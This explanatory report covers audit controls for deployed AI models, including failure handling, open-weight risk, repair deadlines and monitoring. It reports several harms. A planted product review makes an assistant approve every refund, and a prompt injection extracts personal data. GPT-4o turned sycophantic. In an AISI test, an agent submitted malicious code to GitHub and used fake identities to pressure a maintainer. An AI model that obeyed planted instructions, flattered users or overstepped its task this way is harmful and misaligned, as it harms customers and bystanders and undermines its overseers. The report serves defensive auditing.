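# Security controls for deployed AI models: failure handling, open-weight risk, vulnerability deadlines and monitoring

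## What security controls are and who applies them to a deployed model

A security control is a specific measure that reduces a risk to a computer system and that an auditor can check. Requiring a password is a control, and so is restoring a backup every month to test it. Organisations that run AI models need the same controls as anyone who runs software, plus some for problems specific to models. A model can give wrong answers while its servers all work normally, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Organisations therefore face four tasks that older security practice covers only in part: handling model failures, assessing models that anyone can download, fixing weaknesses by a deadline, and monitoring the system once people use it.

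### Controls, principles and laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for information systems. NIST's *security control* glossary entry defines controls, in the sense the catalogue uses, as safeguards that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means that outsiders can't read the data, nobody alters it without permission, and the system works when people need it. NIST's *security control and privacy control* entry also records a wider definition from ISACA, a professional association, under which a control is any means of managing risk, including policies, practices and organisational structures. The wider definition suits AI better because a model can do harm without an intruder. For example, a chatbot might misstate a refund policy, which doesn't fit the narrower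 definition very well.

A control is a specific action that can be checked, such as comparing any answer about refunds with the current policy before showing it to a customer. The comparison leaves a log, which shows whether it ran. A principle such as "AI systems should be reliable" names no action or record, so no company can fail an audit against it. Unlike a principle or a control, a law carries penalties that a regulator or a court can impose on whoever breaks it. Laws often state a result and leave the company to choose the controls that will achieve it. A control is binding only once a law, a contract or the company's own management adopts it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes who is responsible for which part of an AI system. It therefore leaves penalties and liability to regulation, contracts and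 company policy.

A control framework is an organised set of controls that a standards body, government or association issues. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), or AICM. The June 2026 version has 247 controls in 18 subject areas, according to Bregkou (2026) in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes what an organisation's governance of AI should achieve, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management system an organisation uses to run that governance. The EU AI Act is a law whose obligations depend on how risky a use of AI is. AIC4, from Germany's federal office for information security, extends cloud security controls to AI. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Only some of these are catalogues of controls, though all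 are often called frameworks. Bregkou notes that the NIST risk framework deliberately leaves infrastructure security to companion documents such as SP 800-53.

### How an auditor checks a control

Each control in the AICM has a specification, which states what the organisation must do. Separate guidance explains how to do it, and auditing guidelines tell an auditor what to look for. For example, the specification for output validation requires an organisation to check a model's output for signs of attack, failure or unwanted behaviour, and to filter, change or block it where necessary, in line with the organisation's policies and the law. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) add that the checks should run automatically in the process that builds and releases the software, that specific people should be responsible for them,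 and that the organisation should review them at least once a year. The failures to catch include incorrect or incomplete answers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists what the auditor checks. The auditor confirms that a documented process exists and that technical measures detect unsafe output. The auditor also reads reports of red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and looks for changes that resulted from them. The specification sets no acceptable error rate, so a company could pass whether its policy tolerates one wrong answer in fifty or one in five thousand.

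Whatever the control, the auditor needs evidence. CoSAI sorts it into five categories:

- governance evidence, such as policies and approvals
- technical evidence, such as configurations and model cards (the documents in which developers describe their models)
- operational evidence, such as logs and alerts
- assessment evidence, such as test results and red-team reports
- attestation, meaning a third party's statement of compliance, such as an ISO certificate

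A log of blocked answers is stronger evidence than a written policy because it proves that the filter was running, not just that a policy exists. The alliance's auditing guidelines for software releases ask for the results of rollback tests, in which a company practises returning to the previous version. Those results are much better evidence than a rollback plan.

Audits also vary in how thorough they are. Under NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, assessors can examine documents and mechanisms, interview staff, and test the system. Each method has three levels of depth and three of coverage. At the lowest levels, an assessor examining documents skims a small representative sample for the required content and obvious errors. At the highest, the assessor thoroughly analyses a much larger sample. The organisation decides how much effort an assessment deserves, so a customer learns rather little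 from being told only that a control "passed".

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* presents the organization's scheme as a way to document AI security in a public registry. At the first level, a company fills in a questionnaire about itself, which has 320 questions in the current version. An outside auditor is involved only at the second level.

### The parts of a deployed model

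An online furniture retailer, for example, might have an assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. The retailer is an adopter, which means it takes a model that someone else made and runs it in its own service. The assistant has several parts, although customers experience it as one thing.

The weights are a file of numbers that the model learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Serving software loads that file onto processors, passes text to the model, returns the result and controls who may send requests. Filters inspect the customer's message before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. The application is the retailer's own code, which adds standing instructions (the system prompt), fetches documents such as the returns policy, and lets the model look up orders in a database.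 Most users want to know where their order is, but a few want to trick the assistant.

The same bad answer can start in any of these parts. If the assistant promises a refund that the retailer doesn't offer, the application may have fetched last year's policy, the serving software may have cut off the end of a long prompt, an engineer may have switched off a filter, or the model provider may have replaced the weights. Each cause needs a different fix, often from a different company.

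### Hosted and open-weight deployment

Suppose the retailer starts with a hosted model. Every question goes to servers controlled by the model provider or a platform working with it, and the retailer never holds the weights. A year later, the retailer switches to an open-weight model, which it downloads and runs on rented machines. Control of the model has now moved to the retailer, though the assistant on the website may look the same.

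| | Hosted model | Open-weight model that the retailer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see its use | The provider or platform, within the contract's limits; the retailer sees its own traffic | The retailer, if it keeps logs; the model provider sees nothing |
| Who can change it | The provider changes weights and built-in safeguards; the retailer changes its application, and can sometimes fine-tune | The retailer can change everything, including the safeguards |
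| Who can withdraw it | The provider can cut off one customer or all of them | The retailer can switch off its own copy; nobody can recall the others |
| Who can fix it | The provider repairs the model once for every customer; the retailer can only work around a fault until then | The provider may publish a better version; the retailer must install it or make its own repair |

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on open models that a developer that publishes weights can't rescind access or moderate how people use them. Removing the file from a download site achieves little once others have copies. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also fine-tune published weights (train them further on new data), which takes far less computing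 power than training a model from scratch. Some do this to teach a model another language, and others to remove its safeguards.

The retailer also benefits, because its customers' messages no longer go to the model provider and the model stays the same until the retailer changes it. But it loses the provider's monitoring, which may catch an attack that no single customer would recognise because the provider serves thousands of companies. Nobody can monitor a model that way when it runs on thousands of separate machines.

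"Open-weight risk assessment" can refer to two decisions. The retailer decides whether a particular open model is safe enough for its own service, where the main risk falls on the retailer and its customers. A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights at all, and the risk then extends to anyone a stranger might harm with them. A model might work well for the retailer and still give dangerous help to someone else.

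### Five roles and one retailer

The Cloud Security Alliance divides the supply chain into five roles and publishes separate guidelines for each. One company can hold several of them.

| Role | What it does | With the hosted model | With the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying computing infrastructure | Runs the data centre behind the platform | Rents machines to the retailer |
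| Model provider | Trains and distributes the model | Maintains the model behind the service | Published the weights and has no part in running them |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs the platform that connects models to businesses and governs their use | Sells the retailer access, with serving software and basic filters | The retailer does this work itself |
| Application provider | Builds the application for end users | The retailer | The retailer |
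| AI customer | Uses an AI service in its own organisation and controls the risks there | The retailer | The retailer |

Switching models therefore gives the retailer a third role and considerably more work. On rented infrastructure, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for choosing and licensing the model, and for the operating system, serving software, filters and monitoring.

A company that fine-tunes a model takes on part of a fourth role. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines on training security, if a company only uses a finished model, the auditor checks whether the company looked into the provider's practices, for example by reading contracts and audit reports. If the company fine-tunes the model, the auditor inspects the company's own training data, code and machines, and looks for protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training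 data.

CoSAI works through an attack on this kind of assistant. The attacker uses prompt injection, slipping text into the input that the model follows as an instruction, to make the chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems apart so that the damage can't spread. The application developer is responsible for the filters and for the access rules that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data and for its own incident response. In the hosted arrangement, our retailer is both the application developer and the deploying organisation. After the switch, it also runs much of the platform.

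CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party, but it has the agent platform and the application developer share accountability for highly autonomous agents. It also holds the model provider accountable for a model's built-in safety instructions, even when the customer runs the model on its own infrastructure. This is hard to defend for an open-weight model because, as NTIA points out, users can remove the safeguards, and the provider can answer only for the model as it was published.

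Customers tend to hold the company they dealt with responsible. CoSAI recounts how an airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's actual policy on bereavement fares, even though nobody had attacked the chatbot. The customer sued in Canada, and the airline had to pay $812.02.

### How the four tasks connect

Suppose the retailer logs the assistant's inputs and outputs, and the assistant normally approves a refund in 4% of its answers. One day the figure reaches 9%, which triggers an alert. This monitoring has detected a model failure, meaning that the assistant is still running but has stopped doing what the retailer relies on it to do. The retailer contains the failure by sending refund questions to human staff.

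Its engineers then find the cause. The assistant reads product reviews, and someone has posted a review containing an instruction to approve every refund. The failure has revealed a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone could exploit. The vulnerability existed before anyone exploited it. The retailer also has an incident, because it has already paid out money. It ranks the vulnerability by seriousness, sets a deadline for fixing it, and stops the assistant from treating reviews as instructions. Monitoring then shows whether the figure goes back to 4%.

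Before switching to the open model, the retailer should have assessed it by testing how readily it obeys planted instructions and checking whether its developer still issues fixes. The attack gives the retailer a reason to repeat the test. With the hosted model, the retailer could have reported the problem and waited for the provider to improve the model for everyone. It can still report the problem to the open model's developer, but any improved version won't help the assistant until the retailer installs it.

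Events don't always follow this order. A power cut can stop the assistant without revealing a weakness an attacker could use. A researcher may report a flaw in the serving software before it causes a failure, in which case the retailer starts with the deadline.

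## The four controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

In the AI Controls Matrix, control MDS-10 covers monitoring, MDS-11 covers model failure, MDS-12 covers open models, and TVM-08 covers the schedule for fixing vulnerabilities. MDS (Model Security) and TVM (Threat and Vulnerability Management) are two of the matrix's subject areas. Each specification is only a sentence or two long, so readers need the alliance's implementation guidance and audit checks to understand what it means in practice, and these aren't always consistent with each other.

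### Versions, domains and certification

The alliance's Security Controls Catalog Working Group developed the matrix with the alliance's wider research community, building on an older catalogue for cloud services, the Cloud Controls Matrix. Bregkou describes the AI matrix as a superset of version 4.1 of the cloud catalogue. Of its 18 subject areas, or domains, 17 come from that catalogue (one under a new name) and only Model Security is new. Model Security has 13 controls, and the other 234 are in domains that a cloud security team would recognise, such as logging and incident management.

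The first version of the matrix came out in 2025 with 243 controls, which the alliance also calls control objectives. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) followed in October, with separate advice for each of the five roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.0.3 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) belong to an interim version from February 2026. Version 1.1 added four controls in June 2026 and aligned the wording with the current cloud catalogue. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists the Model Security domain among the changes in version 1.1, but according to Bregkou it dates from version 1.0.

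A company starts by listing its AI systems and selecting the controls that apply to its role. It puts those controls in place and then answers the self-assessment questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ. The company earns Level 1 of STAR for AI by submitting its answers to the public registry, and can follow with an outside audit at Level 2.

The alliance gives different guidance to different roles under the same specification. The table covers the four roles closest to the model.

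| Role | MDS-10, monitoring | MDS-11, failure | MDS-12, open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Choose metrics, set alerts, correct the model | Set service-level targets | "Not Applicable" |
| Orchestrated service provider | "Not Applicable" | Set targets, run several models, detect failures, test recovery | Watch for new vulnerabilities, seek peer review |
| Application provider | Watch for drift, set alerts, revise prompts | The same as the orchestrated service provider, and tell users about failures | The same as the orchestrated service provider, plus five assessment steps |
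| AI customer | "Not Applicable" | Set service-level targets | The same as the orchestrated service provider, plus a stated risk tolerance and periodic audits |

### MDS-10: Model Continuous Monitoring

MDS-10 requires an organisation to monitor a model's performance metrics continuously for sudden shifts or unexpected changes in predictions that could make the model perform worse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggests metrics including entropy (roughly, how uncertain the model is about its output) and changes in the distribution of inputs. If performance slips, the provider might fine-tune the model on newer data or retrain it.

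The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists seven checks for this control. The auditor looks for a documented approach, metrics that suit the model and its intended uses, a baseline and an acceptable threshold for each metric, and a method for detecting anomalies. The auditor also reviews the performance reports, the link between monitoring and alerts, and the process for investigating a decline.

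These are sensible things to check, but the organisation chooses the numbers, as it does for output validation. If the refund rate of the furniture retailer's assistant jumped from its usual 4% to 9%, an alert threshold of 6% would catch it but one of 15% wouldn't. Even with the 15% threshold, the retailer could show the auditor a metric, a baseline and a threshold, so passing the audit would depend on whether the auditor asked why 15% was acceptable.

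The wording also fits abrupt changes better than slow ones. If the refund rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would take 50 weeks to go from 4% to 9%, and no single week would look alarming. The audit check on baselines helps detect this kind of drift if the retailer compares each week with the original 4%, not just with the week before.

Some of the duties are divided oddly. MDS-10 is "Not Applicable" to platform operators, although they see every request and response that passes through their serving software. The exemption is partial, because MDS-11 asks the same operators to track error rates and long-term quality trends. Model providers have the fullest monitoring duties, but a provider that publishes its weights can't see how other people's copies perform. It can only monitor its own hosted version, if it has one, and repeat its tests on the published file. The guidance doesn't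 distinguish between models a provider hosts and copies run by others.

### MDS-11: Model Failure

MDS-11 requires an organisation to evaluate the risk that the model or the infrastructure serving it will fail, put measures in place to reduce that risk, and re-evaluate those measures regularly throughout the system's life. Including the infrastructure is useful because customers can't use even a sound model if the software running it has crashed.

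Adopters and platforms do most of the practical work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) recommends running several models, giving the more reliable ones more weight, and acting only when enough of them agree (a quorum). The operator should detect a failing model automatically, stop using it, and wait a while before trying it again. It should also rehearse recovery and have a fallback in case every model fails. The same recommendations apply to application providers.

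These measures are demanding for a furniture shop. Running three models and requiring two to agree on every refund would roughly triple the cost of those answers. Since the specification calls for a risk-based evaluation, the retailer could reasonably send refund questions to its staff whenever the model malfunctions. The list doesn't separate essential measures from those that only make sense for a large service, so the retailer would have to explain its choice to the auditor.

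The Cloud Security Alliance adds a duty only for application providers, who should tell users openly when the model fails or falls short of the contract's terms, and address the problem "in the next model training". Telling users is good advice, but the training requirement assumes that the company building the application also trains the model. A retailer using a hosted model doesn't, so it can only change its prompts, switch suppliers or wait for the model's provider to fix the problem.

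Under this control, AI customers only have to set service-level targets, such as the proportion of requests that the service must answer correctly or on time. In a neighbouring control on service management, the Cloud Security Alliance partly makes up for this by asking customers to keep contingency plans for a model that becomes unavailable or deteriorates, and to check periodically whether the supplier meets its commitments.

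The implementation guidance for MDS-11 also gives model providers only service-level targets to set, but these targets appear in none of the providers' seven audit checks. The auditor examines whether the provider has documented the model characteristics that matter for redundancy, whether the model works in redundant deployments, and whether several variants are available. Other checks cover backups, likely failure modes and tests in redundant configurations. A provider that followed the guidance exactly could therefore have none of the evidence the auditor needs.

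One check is also technically doubtful. The Cloud Security Alliance gives mixture-of-experts and ensemble models as examples of designs with "inherent redundancy". A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. The design saves computation because most experts are idle at any moment.

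The idle experts aren't spares, though, because each learned different things during training. Nothing in the design makes the router avoid an expert with corrupted weights. If one expert in one layer were faulty and the router used all eight equally often, a quarter of tokens would pass through the faulty expert. If the router also chose independently each time, 99.7% of 20-token answers would include at least one of those tokens. The model might tolerate the damage, but the provider would have to test that.

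The experts also share a router, other layers and usually the same serving software, so a crash stops all of them. A planted instruction that succeeds affects the whole model. Engineers can keep copies of experts on several machines, but the redundancy then comes from the copies, and any other kind of model can be copied too. An ensemble is a much better example of redundancy, because its separate models each answer the whole question and the operator can remove one that fails. Even then, models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

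### MDS-12: Open Model Risk Assessment

MDS-12 requires a process for evaluating the risks of open models, periodic reviews of those risks, and a process for monitoring and reducing any vulnerabilities found. The specification doesn't make clear whether these are the retailer's risks in using an open model or the developer's in publishing one.

The implementation guidance treats it as the retailer's problem. The Cloud Security Alliance sets out five steps for application providers:

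1. Identify the threats that are specific to open-weight models.
2. Assess the source, including the model's origin, its documentation, and the integrity of its weights and training data.
3. Attack the model with automated tools and compare the results with risk thresholds chosen in advance.
4. Inspect the code and weights without running them, then run the model in an isolated environment and observe its behaviour.
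5. Rank the vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood and how easily someone could exploit them, and reduce the risk with patches, access controls or retraining.

This is the most practical guidance for any of the four controls. Requiring thresholds in advance is particularly valuable because a company that has spent months building on a model will be tempted to find its test results acceptable. But an adopter may not be able to complete the step on the source. Many developers publish weights without the training data, so the retailer can't inspect what the model learned from, though it can check that nobody altered the file after publication.

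The other adopter roles have much less to do. AI customers should define their tolerance for the risks of open-weight models and audit their risk management periodically. Platform operators have only the two guidelines shared by all adopters, which are to monitor and update the model and to "eventually engage" with the wider AI community for peer review. A platform that offers open models to thousands of businesses therefore has less to do under MDS-12 than one retailer using a single model. Neighbouring controls partly make up for this. For example, MDS-09 requires checking the model's cryptographic signature whenever the model changes hands, and MDS-13 requires secure file formats.

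The implementation guidance for MDS-12 is "Not Applicable" for model providers, but the auditing guidelines for the same role list six things to examine: the provider's method for assessing open-weight models, its catalogue of vulnerabilities that come from exposing the weights, its mitigations, its process for updating the assessment, its advice to users, and its security tests for open-weight scenarios. A provider and its auditor could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the control applies to the provider.

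The most likely explanation is that different people wrote the two documents with different questions in mind. The implementation guidance covers using someone else's model, while the audit checks cover looking after a model the provider has published. Neither covers the decision to publish. A developer could pass all six checks without considering whether strangers might use the weights to cause serious harm, or whether the release would let those strangers do anything they couldn't already do.

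"Not Applicable" is also the wrong answer to the adopter's question for some model providers. The alliance counts companies that distribute fine-tuned models as model providers. Many of them start from somebody else's open-weight model and inherit its weaknesses, so they need the five steps as much as the retailer does.

The check on mitigations gives three examples: weight obfuscation, defensive distillation and "architectural hardening". The first two are recognisable techniques, but neither offers much protection once the weights are public. The third is too vague to identify a specific technique.

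Weight obfuscation means disguising a model's weights so that people can't easily interpret or reuse them. It might slow down someone who steals the weights of a hosted model. But an open-weight model has to run on the machines of the people who download it, and anyone who can run it there can usually fine-tune it. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight based on how it affects the model's errors, so the attacker doesn't need to understand what the weights mean.

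For example, a developer could shuffle the units in one layer and rearrange the connections to the next layer to match. The file would look different, but the model would give the same answers, and an attacker could remove its safeguards just as easily. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware would be a real obstacle, but then outsiders couldn't freely run and modify the model, so it would no longer be open-weight.

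Defensive distillation trains a second model to imitate the first model's probabilities instead of just its final choices. Researchers developed it to protect classifiers, such as image-recognition models, against inputs with tiny changes that cause errors. During training, the developer divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, but skips this division once the model is in use. This pushes the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that an attacker who tests small changes to the input sees almost no effect on them.

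An attacker who has the weights can restore the division. If the raw scores of two possible answers differ by 40, the model gives the lower-scoring answer a probability of about four in a billion billion, and small changes to the input have no visible effect. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 20 reduces the difference to 2 and raises that probability to 12%, which is easy to increase or decrease by changing the input. The technique also does not protect against fine-tuning, in which the attacker changes the model rather than the input.

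### TVM-08 and the controls around it

TVM-08, "Vulnerability Remediation Schedule", requires processes and technical measures, based on identified risks, that support both scheduled and emergency responses when an organisation identifies a vulnerability. It doesn't specify how many days the organisation has to respond. It makes more sense alongside TVM-03, which requires organisations to look for vulnerabilities at least monthly, and TVM-09, which requires them to rank what they find by risk using an industry-recognised framework.

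The alliance's example of such a framework is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Organisations should adjust the ranking for active threats and the importance of the affected system. Model providers should also consider what a flaw could do to a model's integrity and accuracy. Under TVM-09, the auditor checks that the provider has a ranking method, that the method is risk-based, and that it complies with recognised standards.

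Suppose the retailer scans its systems on the first of every month, and somebody publishes a flaw in its serving software on 2 March. The retailer finds the flaw on 1 April, ranks it as serious and applies its deadline of 30 days. If it fixes the flaw on the last permitted day, 1 May, the assistant has been exposed for 60 days, yet the retailer has complied with TVM-03 and kept to its own schedule. With a deadline of 180 days, the assistant could have been exposed for seven months, because TVM-08 sets no numerical limit that would prevent it.

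TVM-03 covers only assets that the organisation manages, so the retailer doesn't have to scan the serving software until it switches to an open-weight model. Scanners are also much better at finding known software flaws than weaknesses in a model's behaviour. The retailer's monthly scan wouldn't have revealed that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in product reviews.

The audit checks for TVM-03 and TVM-08 appear to be partly swapped. The first check under TVM-08 is whether the model provider has processes to detect vulnerabilities at least monthly, which is what TVM-03 requires. The other four are general and cover whether the measures comply with regulations and good practice, and whether the provider has implemented them, measures how well they work and reviews them. None mentions a remediation schedule. The checks under TVM-03 include two that belong under TVM-08. The auditor should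 verify that the remediation schedule covers the software used to build and run models, and that the provider has an emergency process for flaws that could let someone steal or manipulate a model.

As a result, an auditor who worked through the TVM-08 checks one by one could approve a company that scans every month but has no timetable for repairs. The specification requires scheduled responses, and a careful auditor would ask about them, but the alliance publishes checks partly so that the result doesn't depend on how careful the auditor is.

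The implementation guidance for TVM-08 has a similar problem. It deals almost entirely with threat intelligence, meaning information about new attacks and the people behind them. The only other item is a recommendation to give staff privileged access only when they need it. Some nearby controls also have guidance that doesn't match their titles. TVM-07 is about penetration testing, in which outsiders try to break into a system, but six of its seven shared guidelines are about assessing and communicating the impact of vulnerabilities. Some of the text may have moved when the alliance reorganised the domain.

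Other controls in the matrix do give advice about deadlines. In TVM-01, the Cloud Security Alliance asks organisations to set repair times based on a flaw's business impact and the likelihood that someone will exploit it. In TVM-11, it asks them to keep a central record of each vulnerability's owner, severity and due date. A company would end up with a decent schedule if it read the whole domain, but probably not if it read only the control with "schedule" in its title.

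### The case for general wording

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Cloud Security Alliance's peer-review page for its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* describes the audit steps as a generic guide that is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. In the 2026 guidelines for model providers, the alliance also asks auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures, because the technology and the rules are changing quickly.

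This approach makes sense because the same text has to work for a furniture shop, a hospital and a company that trains its own models. The shop might tolerate a small rise in wrong answers that would be unacceptable in a hospital. A fixed repair deadline of, say, 30 days would be far too long for a flaw that attackers are already using, but might be too short for retraining and retesting a model. Companies might also treat the deadline as a target and take the full 30 days over a repair that needed three.

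These arguments justify leaving out a universal repair deadline, but the matrix does set intervals for other tasks. It requires monthly vulnerability detection, weekly updates to detection tools, and at least yearly checks that nobody has altered a model file. For repairs, the alliance could have required each company to set its own deadline for each level of severity, and told auditors to compare a sample of past repairs with those deadlines. The checks for AIS-07, a separate control on application vulnerabilities, are already similar. The auditor looks for agreed repair times in the company's policy and samples tickets and patch logs to see whether repairs were timely.

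Relying on professional judgement also requires a professional to do the assessment, but at Level 1 of STAR for AI the company interprets the wording itself and has an obvious interest in a generous reading. Flexibility doesn't explain what look like editing mistakes either. The checks for model providers under MDS-13 describe the duties of orchestrated service providers, and a model-provider check under SEF-02, a control on responding to incidents promptly, concerns the application provider's policies.

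A customer who sees either level of certification should therefore ask the company for its own alert thresholds and repair deadlines, and for a record of how often it has missed them.

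## What counts as a model failure and how to contain one

A model fails when it, or the system serving it, stops doing what people rely on it to do. MDS-11 doesn't list the kinds of failure, although the right response depends on the kind. Restarting a crashed server will bring the furniture retailer's assistant back online, but it won't help if the model's provider has trained the assistant to tell customers whatever they want to hear.

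### Five kinds of failure

| Kind | What happens | At the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | No answer arrives, or it arrives too late to use | The chat window shows an error for 40 minutes |
| Silent loss of quality | Answers keep arriving but are worse than before, and no alarm goes off | An update cuts off long prompts, so the assistant answers without the returns policy |
| Wrong output within normal quality | The system makes a mistake of a kind it has always made, at its usual rate | The assistant misstates a delivery date, as it does once in every hundred answers |
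| Harmful conduct by a working model | The model is as capable as ever and nobody has attacked it, but it harms people or goes beyond what its operator allowed | The assistant pushes a hesitant customer into a loan she can't afford |
| Compromise by an attacker | An outsider makes the system act on the outsider's behalf | A planted product review makes the assistant approve every refund |

Companies can easily overlook wrong output when a model is performing at its normal quality. Suppose the retailer tested the assistant, found that it misstated one delivery date in a hundred, and accepted that rate. If the assistant answers 5,000 delivery questions a day, about 50 customers a day get a wrong date. The assistant works as well as it did in testing, so no alarm goes off and there is no better version to restore. The retailer can protect those customers only by changing the design, for example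 by having the application copy the date from the order database instead of letting the model write it.

Kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart at first. When the assistant's refund rate jumped, an engineer might have blamed a software update instead of a planted review. Sending refund questions to staff was the right first step either way, so a containment plan should start from the symptoms staff can see and leave finding the cause for later.

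### Failures, vulnerabilities and incidents

A failure can occur without a vulnerability and without an incident, which here means an event that causes harm or breaches security. For example, the retailer has had a failure but no incident if a power cut takes the assistant offline at three in the morning and no customer tries to use it. No vulnerability was involved either.

An incident can also happen when the model is working properly. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes a security breach in which unauthorised users reached Mythos, a restricted cybersecurity model, through a contractor. Nothing suggests that the model malfunctioned. The OECD's monitor separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. The entry notes that the news article it is based on described no actual harm, so a company that recorded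 only harm would leave this breach out.

Some companies use "incident" more loosely. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) uses the word for a decline in the quality of its models' answers. A customer whose contract promises notice of every incident should find out what the supplier means by the word.

### Three real failures

That notice concerned the Claude models. Users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up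 messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the token the model had rated most probable. Anthropic had installed a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024, and its engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

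Users noticed this silent loss of quality well before the company's tests did. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which made the damage hard to measure, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average failure rate. If 10% of tasks normally fail and the wrong server doubles that rate, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 10.08%, and misrouting 16% raises it to 11.6%. Engineers who compared the two groups of servers directly would see 10% against 20%. Complaints later returned. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash in April 2026 over the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company published another postmortem.

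The second case was a failure of the model's behaviour, not of software. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of these changes added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

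OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead.

This was harmful conduct by a working model. Users rated the new version higher, although OpenAI's return to the previous version could be seen as a sign that quality had fallen. A company that measures quality only by customer satisfaction would record this failure as an improvement. OpenAI raises concerns about mental health and emotional dependence but doesn't document a particular injury, so its account establishes a failure but not clearly an incident.

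In the third case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had several models act as agents and try to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI left internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

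In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The attack was harmful conduct rather than a compromise, because no outsider had taken control of the model. The model carried out the attack itself while pursuing the task AISI had set, and its skills were intact. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. This may have contributed, but the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

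AISI called the event a security incident, although it found no evidence of real-world harm. That label seems right, though a strict reader might prefer "near miss". The agent targeted real people and broke GitHub's terms of service, and AISI had to help remove what the agent left behind. A stranger's caution prevented the harm.

### What each containment method can do

Containment limits the damage while engineers look for the cause.

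| Method | Works against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Failure detection | Outages, and any decline that the checks measure | Errors at the usual rate, and behaviour nobody thought to test |
| Automatic exclusion | Outages and obvious faults on some servers | Faults that every copy of the model shares |
| Fallback to a simpler system or a person | All five kinds, once something triggers it | Failures that nobody notices |
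| Quorum voting | Mistakes that only one of the models makes | Mistakes that the models share |
| Rollback | Quality loss or harmful conduct that arrived with an update | Old faults, and attacks that work on both versions |
| Emergency stop | Harmful conduct and compromise | Damage already done |
| Controlled restart | A fault that returns soon after the repair | A fault too rare to appear during the trial period |

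Detection has to come first because the other methods mostly depend on it. The simplest check sends the model a request every few seconds and waits for a reply, which catches little besides outages. Another sends questions with known answers, such as how long customers have to return a sofa. This can catch a loss of quality, but only on the subjects the questions cover. People were the first to find the problem in the Claude case, and some expert testers noticed the one in the GPT-4o case before the release. A company should therefore give staff and customers a quick way to report bad answers and have someone read the reports.

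### Excluding a bad server and falling back

Automatic exclusion, which engineers often call a circuit breaker, acts on the results of the checks. If the retailer ran its open-weight model on three servers, it might use this rule:

1. When 10 of the last 50 requests to a server fail, stop sending requests there and divide them between the other two.
2. Wait one minute, then send the server five trial requests.
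3. If all five succeed, return the server to service. If any of them fails, wait two minutes before the next trial, then four.

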